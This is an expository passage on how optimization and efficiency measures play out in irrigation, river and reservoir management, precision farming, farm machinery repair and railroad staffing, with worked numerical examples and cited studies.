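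Automation was one part of a modernization programme that cost about A$2 billion and finished in 2020. The programme also lined or closed channels and replaced old meters. Its managers reported savings of 429 gigalitres (429 billion litres) a year, calculated against conditions in 2004–05. That total combines several kinds of water.

| Source of the saving | What the programme did | Is it new water for the basin? |
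|---|---|---|
| Spills from the ends of channels | Matched the flow to orders | Only the part that was not already reaching a creek, wetland or other user |
| Leaks and seepage | Lined or repaired channels | Only the part that was not reaching a river or usable groundwater |
| Evaporation from channels | Closed some channels | Yes |
| Meters that read too low | Installed accurate ones | It frees water, but by giving farmers less than they used to receive |

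Automation mainly reduces spills, and the gate records are good evidence that spills fell. The canal company saved water, but part of that saving came from creeks and wetlands that the spills had fed, so the programme had to set water aside for several of them.

Victoria's auditor-general criticized the state in 2010 for committing about A$1 billion to the work without thoroughly checking the expected savings. The dispute over return flows covers the whole basin, where the government promised to return 2,750 gigalitres to the environment. Mike Young, a water policy professor at the University of Adelaide, argued in Open Forum's *More efficient irrigation doesn’t help the environment* that most people would expect that figure to be net of lost return flows. He added that Australian water administrators first heard about the problem in 2000.

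Researchers at the University of Melbourne estimated that efficiency projects in the basin had reduced return flows by about 121 gigalitres a year, less than half of the water recovered. Grafton and Williams argued that the loss could be much larger. The estimates differ widely because few places measure return flows. Better gates cannot resolve the disagreement, because they measure only the water passing through the canal and the disputed water leaves through the soil.

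### Draining the Menindee Lakes to limit evaporation

The Menindee Lakes lie beside the Darling River in the dry far west of New South Wales. Engineers connected these shallow natural basins to the river in the mid-twentieth century and turned them into reservoirs that can hold about 1,700 gigalitres. When full, they can lose several hundred gigalitres a year to evaporation.

Two thresholds determine who controls the water. Once the lakes rise above 640 gigalitres, the Murray–Darling Basin Authority can use their water to supply users along the Murray, which the Darling joins downstream. It keeps that power until the lakes fall below 480 gigalitres, when control passes to New South Wales, which holds the remaining water for local needs.

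While the authority had control, it generally used Menindee's water before drawing on the deep mountain reservoirs. This is sensible if the aim is to limit evaporation, because a deep, cool reservoir keeps most of its water until the following summer, while Menindee's shallow lakes lose much of theirs. Over many years, using the lakes first gives the Murray's farms and towns more water.

But the people and fish of the lower Darling depend on the lakes between floods, and the floods are irregular. Suppose the lakes hold 600 units, lose a third of their water each year and receive no inflow. If operators release nothing, 400 units remain after one year and about 270 after two. If they first send 400 to the Murray, about 130 remain after one year and 90 after two. The early release reduces evaporation, so an operator who counts only evaporation will always prefer it, but it leaves the lower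 river with a third as much water after two dry years. The 480-gigalitre threshold was supposed to protect local users, but that reserve also shrinks if no flood comes.

The lakes filled in 2012 and mostly refilled in late 2016. Both times, releases and evaporation lowered them within about two years. The authority was still drawing on the water during 2017, and control returned to New South Wales that December. Hardly any new water came down the Darling in 2018, and the lakes were almost dry by the end of that year.

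### The fish deaths of 2018–19

Fish died in large numbers near the town of Menindee three times between mid-December 2018 and late January 2019. The dead included Murray cod that were decades old, and estimates of the total range from hundreds of thousands to more than a million fish.

Scientists largely agree on the immediate cause of the fish deaths. The river had stopped flowing, and in the heat it separated into a warm upper layer and a cool lower one. Algae bloomed near the surface, while bacteria used up the oxygen below. When a cold front arrived, the layers mixed and left too little oxygen at every depth. The fish could not swim away because weirs and dry riverbed blocked them.

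Two inquiries reported in early 2019. The federal water minister had asked for one from an independent panel chaired by the hydrologist Rob Vertessy, and the opposition leader had asked for the other from the Australian Academy of Science. They agreed on the chemistry but differed on how much weight to give its underlying causes.

| | Official panel | Academy of Science |
|---|---|---|
| Drought and heat | Exceptional, beyond anything in the climate record | Severe but not unprecedented |
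| Water taken by irrigators upstream | Contributed by reducing low flows over the longer term | More important than the drought |
| Lake operations | Left the lower Darling with little in reserve | Also contributed, by depleting local reserves |

The Academy argued that the weather alone could not explain the deaths, because earlier droughts of similar severity had not killed fish on this scale. The panel argued that the heat and lack of inflow were worse than in those droughts, and that irrigators could take little from a river that had almost stopped. But it accepted that earlier rule changes had let irrigators upstream take more water when flows were low. This matters because small flows between droughts refill the waterholes where fish survive.

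The inquiries therefore agreed more closely about the lakes than about drought and extraction. The panel suggested that governments consider new operating procedures to make the lower Darling more resilient to drought. Since the releases had followed the existing rules, better compliance would not have kept more water in the lakes. A larger reserve might have kept the river flowing for longer, though neither inquiry could show that the reserve would have lasted through the whole drought.

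New South Wales had planned to reshape the lakes and run them lower, to cut evaporation by about 106 gigalitres a year. The saving would have counted towards the water that the basin plan required governments to recover for the environment. Local people strongly opposed the project, and the state later gave up the original design.

### Full lakes and more dead fish in 2023

In March 2023, fish died at Menindee again, in far greater numbers. Estimates reached 20 to 30 million dead fish, mostly bony herring, a small native species. The lakes were full after major floods, so a lack of stored water cannot have been the cause.

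The floods had let the herring multiply and had washed leaves and other organic matter into the river, which used up oxygen as it decayed. When the floods receded and the weather turned hot, a huge number of fish were left in a short stretch of river without enough oxygen. A review by the state's chief scientist also found that lack of oxygen was the immediate cause, and it blamed the long decline of the whole river system. It found that the environmental protections in water law were missing from everyday policy and operations.

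A rule that simply kept more water in the lakes would therefore help in a drought but would not prevent every disaster. After a flood, the timing and quality of releases and whether fish can get past the weirs matter more. In both cases, stored volume is a poor measure of the river's health.

### How a forecast cuts water on the Colorado

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states and Mexico, according to the Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026). Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, releases water to Lake Mead, behind Hoover Dam. Lake Mead supplies the Lower Basin states of Arizona, California and Nevada.

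By 2007 the river was in the worst eight-year drought in over a century of records, as the Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* (2007) noted. There were no objective criteria for running the reservoirs when they were low. The new guidelines tied water cuts to a forecast:

1. Every month the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, publishes projected levels for 12 reservoirs over the next two years. This is the 24-Month Study.
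2. In August, officials look up the projected level of Lake Mead for the coming 1 January.
3. If the level is below 1,075 feet above sea level, the Secretary of the Interior declares a shortage for the next year, and the projected level determines its size.

AquaPedia's *2007 Interim Guidelines for Colorado River Operations* lists the thresholds. The cuts are measured in acre-feet. An acre-foot is the amount of water that covers an acre to a depth of one foot.

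| Projected level of Lake Mead | Combined cut for Arizona and Nevada |
|---|---|
| Above 1,075 feet | None |
| 1,050 to 1,075 feet | 333,000 acre-feet |
| 1,025 to 1,050 feet | 417,000 acre-feet |
| Below 1,025 feet | 500,000 acre-feet |

If Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet, the Secretary had to consult the states about further steps. A 2019 agreement added contributions that began at higher lake levels. According to the Water Education Foundation's *Colorado River 2007 Interim Guidelines And Drought Contingency Plans*, Arizona and Nevada left 200,000 acre-feet in the lake in 2020 and Mexico left 41,000. In August 2025 the Bureau of Reclamation projected a lake level between 1,050 and 1,075 feet, which set the shortage for 2026.

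A published trigger lets farmers know in August how much water they will receive in January, and the states do not have to renegotiate every dry year. But a small difference in the projection can cause a large cut. Under the 2007 rules, a projected Lake Mead level of 1,076 feet meant no cut, while 1,074 feet meant a cut of 333,000 acre-feet. Water users responded by leaving extra water in the lake to keep it above the threshold.

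Officials sometimes compared the thresholds with a figure other than Lake Mead's expected level. In 2022 they held 480,000 acre-feet back in Lake Powell to protect the dam, then calculated the next year's shortage as though that water had reached Lake Mead. This spared the Lower Basin a deeper cut for a decision it had not made, but the cut assumed more water than Lake Mead held.

### A projection based on a wetter river

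For the 24-Month Study, forecasters use a watershed model with current snow and soil moisture for the months immediately ahead, and statistics from a 30-year reference period for the second year. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Reclamation's 24-Month Study Lake Powell Projections* (Wang, Udall and colleagues, 2022) compared the studies' projections from 2010 to 2021 with what happened.

Until autumn 2021 the reference period was 1981 to 2010, which included the very wet mid-1980s. Median inflow to Lake Powell in those years was 9.5 million acre-feet a year. The median for the next reference period, 1991 to 2020, is 9.2 million, still half a million above the median since 2001. An unbiased middle forecast should be too high about half the time. Of the forecasts made between October and May for the following water year (October to September), 60 to 75 percent were too high.

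The worst forecast errors came in dry years. In October 2010, the study projected an inflow of 11.2 million acre-feet for the 2012 water year. The forecast was still 9 million in January 2012 and did not drop to a realistic 5 million until May, after most of the snow had melted.

The study also includes a "minimum probable" forecast, a dry scenario that actual inflows were supposed to fall below only one time in ten. In the second year, they fell below it more than a quarter of the time. One reason is that the forecasters treated two extremely dry years in a row as unlikely and used a milder drought for the second year.

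The newer reference period did not solve the problem. Fleck, Castle and colleagues (2025) noted in *Awaiting the Colorado River 24-Month Study* that Lake Powell held 7.46 million acre-feet at the end of July 2025, compared with 10.36 million in the middle forecast a year earlier. The lake was 38 feet lower than projected. They attributed the error to a changing climate rather than bias at the bureau, and advised the region to plan for the minimum forecast or worse.

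However, the August trigger relies on a projection only about five months ahead, and errors over that period were smaller. Wang and colleagues found that the August study overestimated Lake Powell's end-of-year level by up to about 10 feet. The September study was within about 5 feet, so waiting a month would have improved the decision but given farmers less notice.

### Cuts smaller than the shortfall

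Even with a perfect forecast, the cuts would have been too small. In a normal year under the old rules, Lake Mead lost about 1.2 million acre-feet more to deliveries and evaporation than it received. The largest cut in the 2007 guidelines was 500,000 acre-feet. The 2019 agreement narrowed the gap, but the largest water savings it required applied only after the lake had fallen much further.

The Colorado River was also shrinking. *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (Colorado River Research Group, 2026) reports that the river's natural flow has been 21 percent below the twentieth-century average since 2000, and 32 percent below it in the past seven years. The Department of the Interior now accepts that two decades of agreements were not strong enough to stop the reservoirs from falling.

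The winter of 2025–26 brought the lowest snowpack since records began in the 1930s. In spring 2026 the department cut the year's release from Lake Powell by about 1.5 million acre-feet, to 6 million, and sent extra water down from Flaming Gorge, a reservoir upstream. By August, Powell and Mead together held 12.5 million acre-feet, roughly a quarter of their capacity and less than at any time since Powell began to fill in 1963.

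The main danger is at Glen Canyon Dam, which can no longer generate electricity if Lake Powell falls below 3,490 feet. Below that level, water can leave only through lower outlets that engineers do not trust for prolonged use. In June 2026, the Bureau of Reclamation projected that the lake would reach that level the following spring, according to Basin Now's *Bureau Of Reclamation Releases ‘June 24-Month Study’* (2026). But the projection assumed rules that were about to expire, so it was more a warning about those rules than a forecast.

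### The rules for 2027 and 2028

The seven Colorado River states could not agree on new long-term rules, so the Department of the Interior imposed its own. A ten-year framework sets outer limits, and the department's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) cover the first two years.

At Lake Mead, a fixed cut replaces the tiers. The Lower Basin gets 6.25 million acre-feet a year instead of 7.5 million, whatever the August study projects. The three states will divide the cut among themselves if they sign the necessary agreements.

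| State | Cut (acre-feet) | Share of its normal allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 760,000 | 27% |
| California | 440,000 | 10% |
| Nevada | 50,000 | 17% |

The cut of 1.25 million acre-feet is about as large as the old gap at Lake Mead, but that gap was based on larger releases from Lake Powell than the lake can now support. Water users are supposed to conserve another 700,000 acre-feet through voluntary agreements by the end of 2028. If Lake Mead is projected to fall below 1,010 feet within a year, the Secretary must consult the states and tribes, but no further cut is automatic.

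Releases from Lake Powell still depend on the forecast. Suppose the August study projects a level of 3,550 feet for 1 October. Officials test annual releases of 8 million, 7.5 million and 7 million acre-feet, in that order, and start with the first that would keep the lake above 3,510 feet all year. They check again each month from October to April, and if the snow is poor they can reduce the release to 6 million while sending down water from reservoirs upstream. When the lake is lower, they may wait until April to set the annual figure. If it could fall below 3,500 feet, they consult the states and may reduce the release to 5 million.

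The monthly checks are an improvement because a bad August forecast no longer fixes the release for months. But the rules still use the middle forecast, despite the evidence that it has run high, and the buffer between 3,510 and 3,500 feet is only 10 feet. Wang and colleagues found that April forecasts of Lake Powell's level at the end of September had been off by as much as 20 feet in either direction. The new April decision looks further ahead, to the following March. A low lake also drops further for each acre-foot it loses, because the canyon is narrower near the bottom, so the same error in the inflow now causes a bigger error in the level.

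These rules protect a dam and divide a supply, but they don't guarantee water for the river's delta in Mexico. The delta has done best where it had its own allocation. The research group reports that delivering water to managed sites and planting trees had restored 559 hectares by December 2025 and brought back birds and beavers. These targeted deliveries helped wildlife more than a large, widely publicized release down the river channel in 2014.

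Nevada sued over the framework on 24 August 2026, objecting mainly to what might follow the first two years. The state could lose more than 70 percent of its allocation, according to *Nevada Files Lawsuit Against Department of the Interior over Colorado River Operations* (Galang, 2026). Eos reports that the environmental study behind the plan considered Lower Basin cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet, more than twice the present amount. The plan imposes no cuts on the four Upper Basin states, according to *Nevada Sues Over New Colorado River Plan’s ‘Devasting’ Cuts* (Water Resources Research Center, 2026).

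According to *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan* (Casanova, 2026), Arizona asked to join the suit in October. The department has to start work on the next set of rules by October 2027, and by then a court may have changed the framework those rules are supposed to follow.

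## Does precision farming reduce pollution or only costs?

Precision farming uses satellite positioning, sensors and software to treat each part of a field differently. Like efficient irrigation, it is meant to lower bills and reduce harm to the environment. The two often go together, because using less fertilizer saves money and leaves less to wash into rivers. But the software usually calculates the most profitable dose, which on some fields is more than the farmer was using before.

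### From satellite to spreader

A receiver on the tractor calculates its position from navigation satellites such as those of the US Global Positioning System (GPS). On its own, it may be wrong by a metre or more, which is too inaccurate for following a crop row. A second receiver at a known location measures the error and sends out a correction by radio, mobile network or communications satellite. The best correction services reduce the error to a few centimetres, which lets the tractor steer itself. The software can also shut off any part of a sprayer or spreader that is passing over ground it has already treated. This saves inputs on almost any irregularly shaped field, whatever dose the farmer has chosen.

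Varying the dose takes more information:

1. A yield monitor on the combine harvester records how much grain comes in at each spot, which produces a yield map.
2. Soil samples, or a sensor that measures how well the soil conducts electricity, show differences in texture and nutrients.
3. An adviser or a program divides the field into zones and gives each a dose. This is the prescription map.
4. As the tractor moves, a controller looks up the dose for its position and adjusts the flow. This is variable-rate application.

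The University of Vermont's *Precision Payoff* describes trials in which the team sets each zone's nitrogen rate from a realistic yield goal and loads a map of these rates into the spreader's computer. Results so far vary by farm, and erratic weather in 2024 and 2025 has made them harder to interpret.

A prescription map is advice that the farmer accepts before the work starts. Some machines instead set the dose as they move, using light sensors that measure leaf colour or cameras that detect weeds. These machines form a closed loop, since nobody approves each adjustment.

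### One field, three best rates

Any of these systems needs a definition of the right dose. Take a maize field where the yield in kilograms per hectare is

- Y = 5,000 + 60N − 0.15N²,

with N the kilograms of nitrogen applied per hectare. Grain sells for $0.18 a kilogram and nitrogen costs $0.90. The last kilogram of nitrogen adds 60 − 0.3N kilograms of grain, so each one adds less than the one before.

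To maximize yield, the farmer adds nitrogen until another kilogram produces no extra grain, at N = 200. Profit is highest at N = 183, where the extra grain is worth just what the nitrogen costs: 0.18 × (60 − 0.3N) = 0.90. If each kilogram applied also does $1.80 of damage to water and air, its full cost is $2.70, and the same calculation gives N = 150.

| Objective | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) | Farmer's return after fertilizer | Damage | Return minus damage |
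|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most grain | 200 | 11,000 | $1,800 | $360 | $1,440 |
| Most profit | 183 | 10,958 | $1,808 | $330 | $1,478 |
| Most profit after damage | 150 | 10,625 | $1,778 | $270 | $1,508 |

The three optimizers have the same field, data and crop model, and differ only in their objective function. Cutting from 200 to 183 makes the farmer $7.50 a hectare better off and prevents $30 of damage, so farmers have a financial reason to follow good software that recommends it. Cutting further to 150 prevents another $60 of damage but costs the farmer $30, and greater accuracy won't make it profitable because the damage is an externality. Researchers have trained AI controllers with a penalty for leaching, but a farmer who followed one would still bear the whole $30 cost.

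A fee on nitrogen would lower the rate that is best for the farmer, to 150 at $1.80 a kilogram or to 167 at $0.90. The curve makes this response gradual, unlike in the linear program for the cotton district, where a small change in the price of water could change the whole plan.

The numbers are invented but plausible. Palmero, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental and societal costs of maize production decrease by addressing the uncertainty*, reanalysed trials from across the US Corn Belt and found an average yield-maximizing rate of 198 kg and a profit-maximizing rate of 180 kg. They priced leached nitrogen at $18.54 a kilogram, so the damage would be about $1.80 per kilogram applied if about a tenth of it leached. Other estimates of the damage are much higher. Goodkind, Thakrar and colleagues (2023), in *Managing nitrogen in maize production for societal gain*, estimated that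 the health and environmental costs of nitrogen management in Midwestern maize are six times the farmers' profits.

The profit-maximizing nitrogen rate may also be moving further from the rate that accounts for environmental damage. According to AgriNews (2025), an Iowa State University study found that the gap between these two rates grew by 34 percent over 30 years, while the gap between the yield-maximizing and profit-maximizing rates shrank by 79 percent. The university has since released a tool that recommends nitrogen rates based on location, weather, soil nitrogen, planting date, cropping system and market prices (Iowa State University, 2025). These inputs are used to find the profit-maximizing rate, the middle row of the table.

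### Why farmers apply extra

Nobody knows a field's nitrogen response curve in advance. Palmero and colleagues used experiments from 2014 to 2016 in eight states, each with eight nitrogen rates and four repetitions, and kept the 32 sites where they could estimate an optimum. Even after harvest, the range of plausible values for the yield-maximizing rate at these sites averaged 97 kg. Farmers choosing a rate in spring have even less information. Most recommendations still give a single number, and many farmers apply extra to avoid running short in a good year.

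Palmero and colleagues calculated that farmers who now aim for maximum yield could give up some of that insurance, applying 12 to 16 percent less nitrogen, and expect to lose at most 1.4 percent of their grain. They estimated that leaching would fall by about 13 percent and nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas, by about 10 percent. Both estimates come from models rather than samples of water and air. The team judged that farmers would not accept larger cuts without compensation because the risk of yield loss would be too high.

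The Iowa researchers are more pessimistic about deeper cuts. One of them, Archontoulis, told AgriNews that cutting fertilizer to the environmental optimum would reduce yields by about 6 percent while "only slightly reducing nitrogen loss". These positions are largely compatible, because the first kilograms a farmer cuts were doing almost nothing for the crop and later ones were doing more. Much of the nitrate that leaves a maize field also comes from the soil's own organic matter, often in months when no crop is growing to take it up. A winter cover crop can greatly reduce that loss, but a better fertilizer rate has little effect on it.

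One-season trials can also make cuts in nitrogen fertilizer look safer than they are, because crops can draw on nitrogen stored in the soil for a while. *Establishing long-term nitrogen response of global cereals to assess sustainable fertilizer rates* applied Dutch prices to results from a long-running wheat experiment at Broadbalk in England. The lowest rate that gave a good return was 14 kg based on the short-term response, but 61 kg based on the long-term response.

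### What the field trials found

The case for varying the dose within a field is weaker than the case for getting the average right. On the curve, missing the profit-maximizing rate by 20 kg costs only about $11 a hectare. If half the field needs 163 kg and the other half 203, a farmer who spreads 183 everywhere misses by 20 in both halves, so a perfect prescription map is worth about $11 a hectare before the cost of the equipment. The map would not change total nitrogen use or the fertilizer bill, but it would reduce the surplus in the half that needed less, which should help the groundwater.

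In an Ohio trial, the farmer could have gained about $50 an acre by switching to the best uniform nitrogen rate and $1 more by varying the rate within the field, according to the *Crawford County Ohio 2022 grower report*. The best uniform rate was 155 pounds an acre and the farmer's own was 117, so the profitable advice was to apply a third more nitrogen.

*Using on-farm precision experimentation data to analyse maximum return to nitrogen* compares a widely used regional recommendation with the nitrogen rates that turned out to be most profitable in 42 on-farm experiments. The experiments ran in Illinois and Ohio between 2016 and 2021, each on one field in one year. The recommendation was far too high on some fields and far too low on others in the same region and year, and some farmers did better with their own rates. David Bullock, who researches such experiments, says in Strip-Till Farmer's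 *How to Do Your Own On-Farm Precision Ag Experiments* that many of the prescriptions on sale are "really not very good", mainly because they rely on data from other people's fields. He also says variable rates often do not pay on uniform land.

Sensors that read the crop itself get round part of this problem. Kortbein, Bathke and colleagues (2026), in *Active crop canopy sensors improve nitrogen use efficiency in dryland maize*, tested one system on nine unirrigated fields in eastern Nebraska in 2019 and 2020. Each field had five or six repetitions of the farmer's usual practice alongside the sensor treatment. The crop first got a modest base dose. Weeks later, an applicator drove through the maize, compared the colour of the leaves with a well-fertilized strip, and set the second dose as

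- dose = (target − nitrogen already supplied) × √((1 − S) / (1 − S₀)),

where S is the crop's reading divided by that of the strip, and S₀ is what unfertilized plants would score. Say the target is 180 kg, the crop has had 80 and S₀ is 0.7. Plants that score 0.9 then get 58 kg, and plants as green as the strip get none. In the trials even those plants got something, because the farmers had asked for a minimum of 33.6 kg.

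On average the sensor treatment used 38.7 kg less nitrogen per hectare, and seven of the nine fields showed no yield penalty. The reductions were largest where the farmer normally applied a lot of nitrogen. One farmer who normally applied 196 kg got slightly more grain from 137 kg, while another who normally applied 139 kg saved less than a kilogram. On one field the sensor cut 74 kg and the yield fell by about a tenth. Profit was higher on only three of the nine fields, and on one of those the difference was negligible. An earlier set of 55 on-farm trials, which Kortbein and colleagues cite, had better results, with an average gain of $42 a hectare.

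The Nebraska system improved nitrogen efficiency more than profit, which may explain why farmers have been slow to buy it. Its results also depend on the target the farmer enters. If that target is the yield-maximizing rate, the system applies nitrogen precisely to maximize yield. The sensor can also misread drought as nitrogen deficiency, because both turn leaves pale, and more nitrogen will not help a plant that lacks water.

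### Spraying only the weeds

Camera-guided sprayers have a simpler task. Cameras along the boom photograph the ground, software picks out the weeds, and each nozzle opens for a fraction of a second as it passes over one. Spotting green plants on bare soil is fairly easy, and Australian grain farmers have used sensors to do it for years, but telling a weed from a young soybean required machine learning.

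John Deere reported that customers using its See & Spray system in 2024 saved an average of 59 percent of their non-residual herbicide, which kills weeds already growing. In 2025, when the system covered about five million acres, the company reported savings of nearly 50 percent. Iowa State University researchers ran the system over 415 acres of soybeans in 2024 and measured an average saving of 76 percent, with a range of 44 to 91 percent.

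The university found a larger saving than the manufacturer did, which is unusual, but the saving depends mostly on how weedy the field is, not on the machine. If weeds are scattered at random and each triggers a spray over half a square metre, the share of the field sprayed is 1 − e^(−0.5w), where w is the number of weeds per square metre.

| Weeds per square metre | Share of field sprayed | Herbicide saved |
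|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 39% | 61% |
| 5 | 92% | 8% |

Real weeds grow in clumps, so the savings in a weedy field are usually larger than this. Still, farms with the worst weeds use the most herbicide and have the least to gain.

The headline percentages also leave out residual herbicides, which stop seeds from sprouting and have to cover the whole field. If a farmer sprays a residual product once and a non-residual one twice, in equal amounts each time, using 60 percent less of the non-residual product cuts the season's total by 40 percent. Volume is also a rough measure of harm, which depends on how toxic the product is and where it ends up.

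Weed scientists at the University of Arkansas found that camera-guided spraying controlled weeds in soybeans nearly as well as a blanket spray, but the cameras missed some. Missed weeds matter with a species like Palmer amaranth, because a single plant can drop hundreds of thousands of seeds. A farmer can make the system more sensitive, but it will then spray more of the field. One season's saving may therefore overstate the long-run benefit, and a fair trial would have to follow the same fields for several years.

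Even with those reservations, this is the best case for using precision farming to cut pollution. Herbicide that lands on bare soil between weeds does nothing for the farmer, so the profitable choice is usually also the cleaner one.

### When lower costs mean more farming

Using less fertilizer or spray per hectare reduces pollution only if the farm does not use the savings elsewhere. Efficient sprinklers in Kansas led farmers to pump more water, and the same could happen with fertilizer and sprays in two ways.

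The first is a heavier dose. In the maize example, halving the cost of nitrogen raises the profit-maximizing rate from 183 kg to 192 kg. A spreader that gets more of each kilogram into the crop may also raise that rate, because the crop responds better to nitrogen. A farmer who sprays herbicide on only a third of the field can afford a stronger mixture. That could be good practice against resistant weeds, but it could also put more of a toxic product into a ditch.

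Lower costs can also lead farmers to plant more land. Some fields stay in grass because crops there would lose a few dollars an acre, and a technology that saves that much can make them worth planting. If precision equipment cuts nitrogen by 10 percent on every hectare, an 11 percent increase in cropped area cancels the gain, even without counting the lost habitat.

How often this happens is unclear. Field trials can't detect it, because they compare strips within a field that is already farmed. The effect is probably small for fertilizer in places like central Illinois, where nearly all the good land is already planted with maize and soybeans, and larger at the dry edges of the grain belt. A limit on total nitrogen or on new cropland would guard against it, as a cap on water consumption does for irrigation.

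### Two ways to lose a signal

Guidance systems now steer machinery on more than half the area of the main US field crops. Farmers decide for themselves what to plant and when, but many depend on the same few signals, so a single failure can disrupt many farms at once.

In April 2023 a communications satellite, Inmarsat-4 F1, broke down over the Asia-Pacific region. GPS itself kept working, but tractors in Australia and New Zealand lost the correction signal that the satellite relayed, in the middle of sowing in Australia. Many Australian grain farmers sow between the previous year's rows of stubble and keep their wheels on permanent tracks, which nobody can do by eye with a machine more than ten metres wide. Some stopped work until the signal came back. Farmers who got their corrections from a ground base station could carry on.

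Base stations were much less useful on 10 May 2024, when the strongest geomagnetic storm in two decades reached the Earth. About half of the US maize crop was still unplanted. Charged particles from the Sun disturbed the upper atmosphere, which delays satellite signals by an amount the receiver must estimate. A base station's correction works because the signals reaching it and the tractor pass through nearly the same part of the atmosphere. During the storm, the delay varied so sharply over short distances that the correction for one place was wrong for another. Landmark Implement, a Deere dealer in Kansas and Nebraska, told customers that accuracy was badly compromised and advised them to stop using the system.

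Farmers who stopped during the storm lost planting days in a wet spring, but continuing had a less visible risk. The dealer warned that the tractor might have recorded the wrong positions for rows planted during the storm, so a machine following the saved lines weeks later to spray or fertilize could drive over the crop.

A second source of corrections would have solved the first problem but not the second. For a storm, the remedies are forecasts, a receiver that warns the driver when its position is unreliable, and a driver who can plant a reasonably straight row without guidance. The driver's skill is the cheapest of these, but farms lose it as guidance improves.

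### Locked tractors

A satellite problem can stop a farmer's work for a day, but farmers usually lose more time to breakdowns. A mechanic who fits a new electronic part to a modern tractor may have to use software to pair it with the machine before it will work. A fault in the emissions system can sharply reduce the engine's power until someone clears it electronically. For years Deere gave the full version of its repair software only to authorized dealers.

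The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Illinois and Minnesota sued Deere in January 2025, and Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin joined the next month. According to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit*, they accused the company of monopolizing the repair of its own equipment and forcing farmers to use dealers when an independent mechanic might be cheaper, closer or faster. Deere called the suit baseless. *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026) reports that the company denied that the way it distributed its tools was anticompetitive, and argued that it could not monopolize repair services because dealerships, not Deere, provide them directly.

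The two sides settled on 8 July 2026. Under the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which they filed in the federal court for northern Illinois, Deere neither admits nor denies the allegations. For ten years it must:

- offer farmers and independent mechanics repair tools equivalent to those its dealers get, on fair and reasonable terms
- do the same with new tools once more than half of its US dealer locations have them
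- tell dealers not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs
- report regularly to the FTC and the states.

The tools cover tasks such as pairing new parts, clearing fault codes and restarting a machine after an emissions shutdown. Most were due immediately, and the rest, including a way to reprogram a machine without an internet connection, are due by 31 December 2026. Some functions on a few models also need approval from an engine supplier that the order does not name. Deere will pay the states $1 million for their costs.

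In The Farmer's Exchange's *Deere Agrees on Right-to-Repair* (2026), Deere vice president Denver Caldwell called the right-to-repair agreement "good news for our customers". The company says the agreement formalizes its existing commitment to wider access. Repair advocates are more critical of the earlier promises, and 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reports that under previous voluntary agreements, repair tools were often unavailable, overpriced or worse than what dealers had, and farmers had little or no way to enforce the agreements.

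The new terms become legally binding only when Judge Iain Johnston signs the order. The FTC lists the case as pending, though Deere has agreed to comply in the meantime. In a separate class action by farmers, Deere has agreed to pay $99 million to customers who bought repairs from it or its dealers since January 2018. There are more than 200,000 of these customers, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). One of the farmers who originally led the case objects that the compensation is inadequate, and the final hearing is on 19 January 2027.

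Access to repair software may matter less than advocates hope if few farmers use it. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a September Wired report that Deere's repair service had about a thousand daily users a year after its launch. But a farmer who never opens the software still benefits if a nearby independent mechanic uses it.

The settlement deals with repair and leaves Deere's remote connection to its machines in place. In 2022 Russian troops took Deere equipment from a dealership in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, but someone had locked it remotely by the time it reached Chechnya. Whoever controls that connection could in principle stop farmers' machines too, and criminals who already hold food companies to ransom would have an obvious reason to want that control at harvest time.

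## What failed when food supply chains were run for lowest cost?

Railroads, slaughterhouses and food distributors have lowered their costs by keeping few spare crews, machines or days of stock, which they don't need in an ordinary week. When a train, a plant or an ordering system stops, crops keep ripening and animals still need feed, so farmers can suffer losses that never appear in the accounts of the business that cut its reserves.

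### Precision scheduled railroading

Seven large railroads own most of the US freight network. By 2019 six of them had adopted precision scheduled railroading (PSR), a strategy developed by railroad executive E. Hunter Harrison. GAO's *Freight Rail* (2022) found no single definition of PSR, but railroads, unions and shippers associated it with smaller workforces, longer trains, and fewer locomotives and other assets. In 2017 one railroad described the aim of PSR as eliminating "every unnecessary step, every unproductive asset, every extra mile".

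Investors often judge a railroad by its operating ratio, which is operating expenses divided by revenue. A railroad that takes in $100 million and spends $70 million has an operating ratio of 70 percent. The lower the ratio, the more the railroad keeps of each dollar it earns.

| What managers do | Revenue | Expenses | Operating ratio | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100m | $70m | 70% | $30m |
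| Lay off spare crews | $100m | $65m | 65% | $35m |
| Keep the crews, but drop traffic that earns $20m and costs $17m | $80m | $53m | 66% | $27m |

Laying off spare crews improves the ratio as long as nothing goes wrong. Dropping the least profitable traffic also improves it, even though the railroad then earns less in total, so the ratio is an imperfect measure even of what shareholders want. None of these figures includes the cost to a feed mill whose corn arrives late.

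Across the seven railroads, the ratio fell from 73 percent in 2011 to 62 percent in 2021, and some had set a target of 60. The railroads employed 28 percent fewer people by the end of that period, partly because demand had fallen and they were moving about 11 percent less freight. The railroad analyst Paterson (2024) testified that the four biggest US railroads also shipped 11 percent less in farm products in 2023 than in 2003.

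### Who decided to run short of crews?

Railroads use software to plan each car's trip and to help dispatchers decide which train goes first. The software works with the crews and locomotives the company has, and executives decide how many to have.

The large railroads cut 18.5 percent of their workers between January 2016 and February 2020, according to an industry conference speech by Oberman (2022), then chairman of the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroad rates and service. They cut another 10,000 jobs in the first months of the pandemic, and employment kept falling through 2021 even as demand for freight recovered. Oberman estimated that the pandemic cuts saved about $4.8 billion in wages over two and a half years, while the companies paid shareholders nearly $60 billion in dividends and buybacks.

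Better scheduling might have got more out of the remaining crews, but it could not have run trains that had no crew. Software may have contributed indirectly by making a plan with almost no slack look workable, like the plan for the cotton district that used every unit of water.

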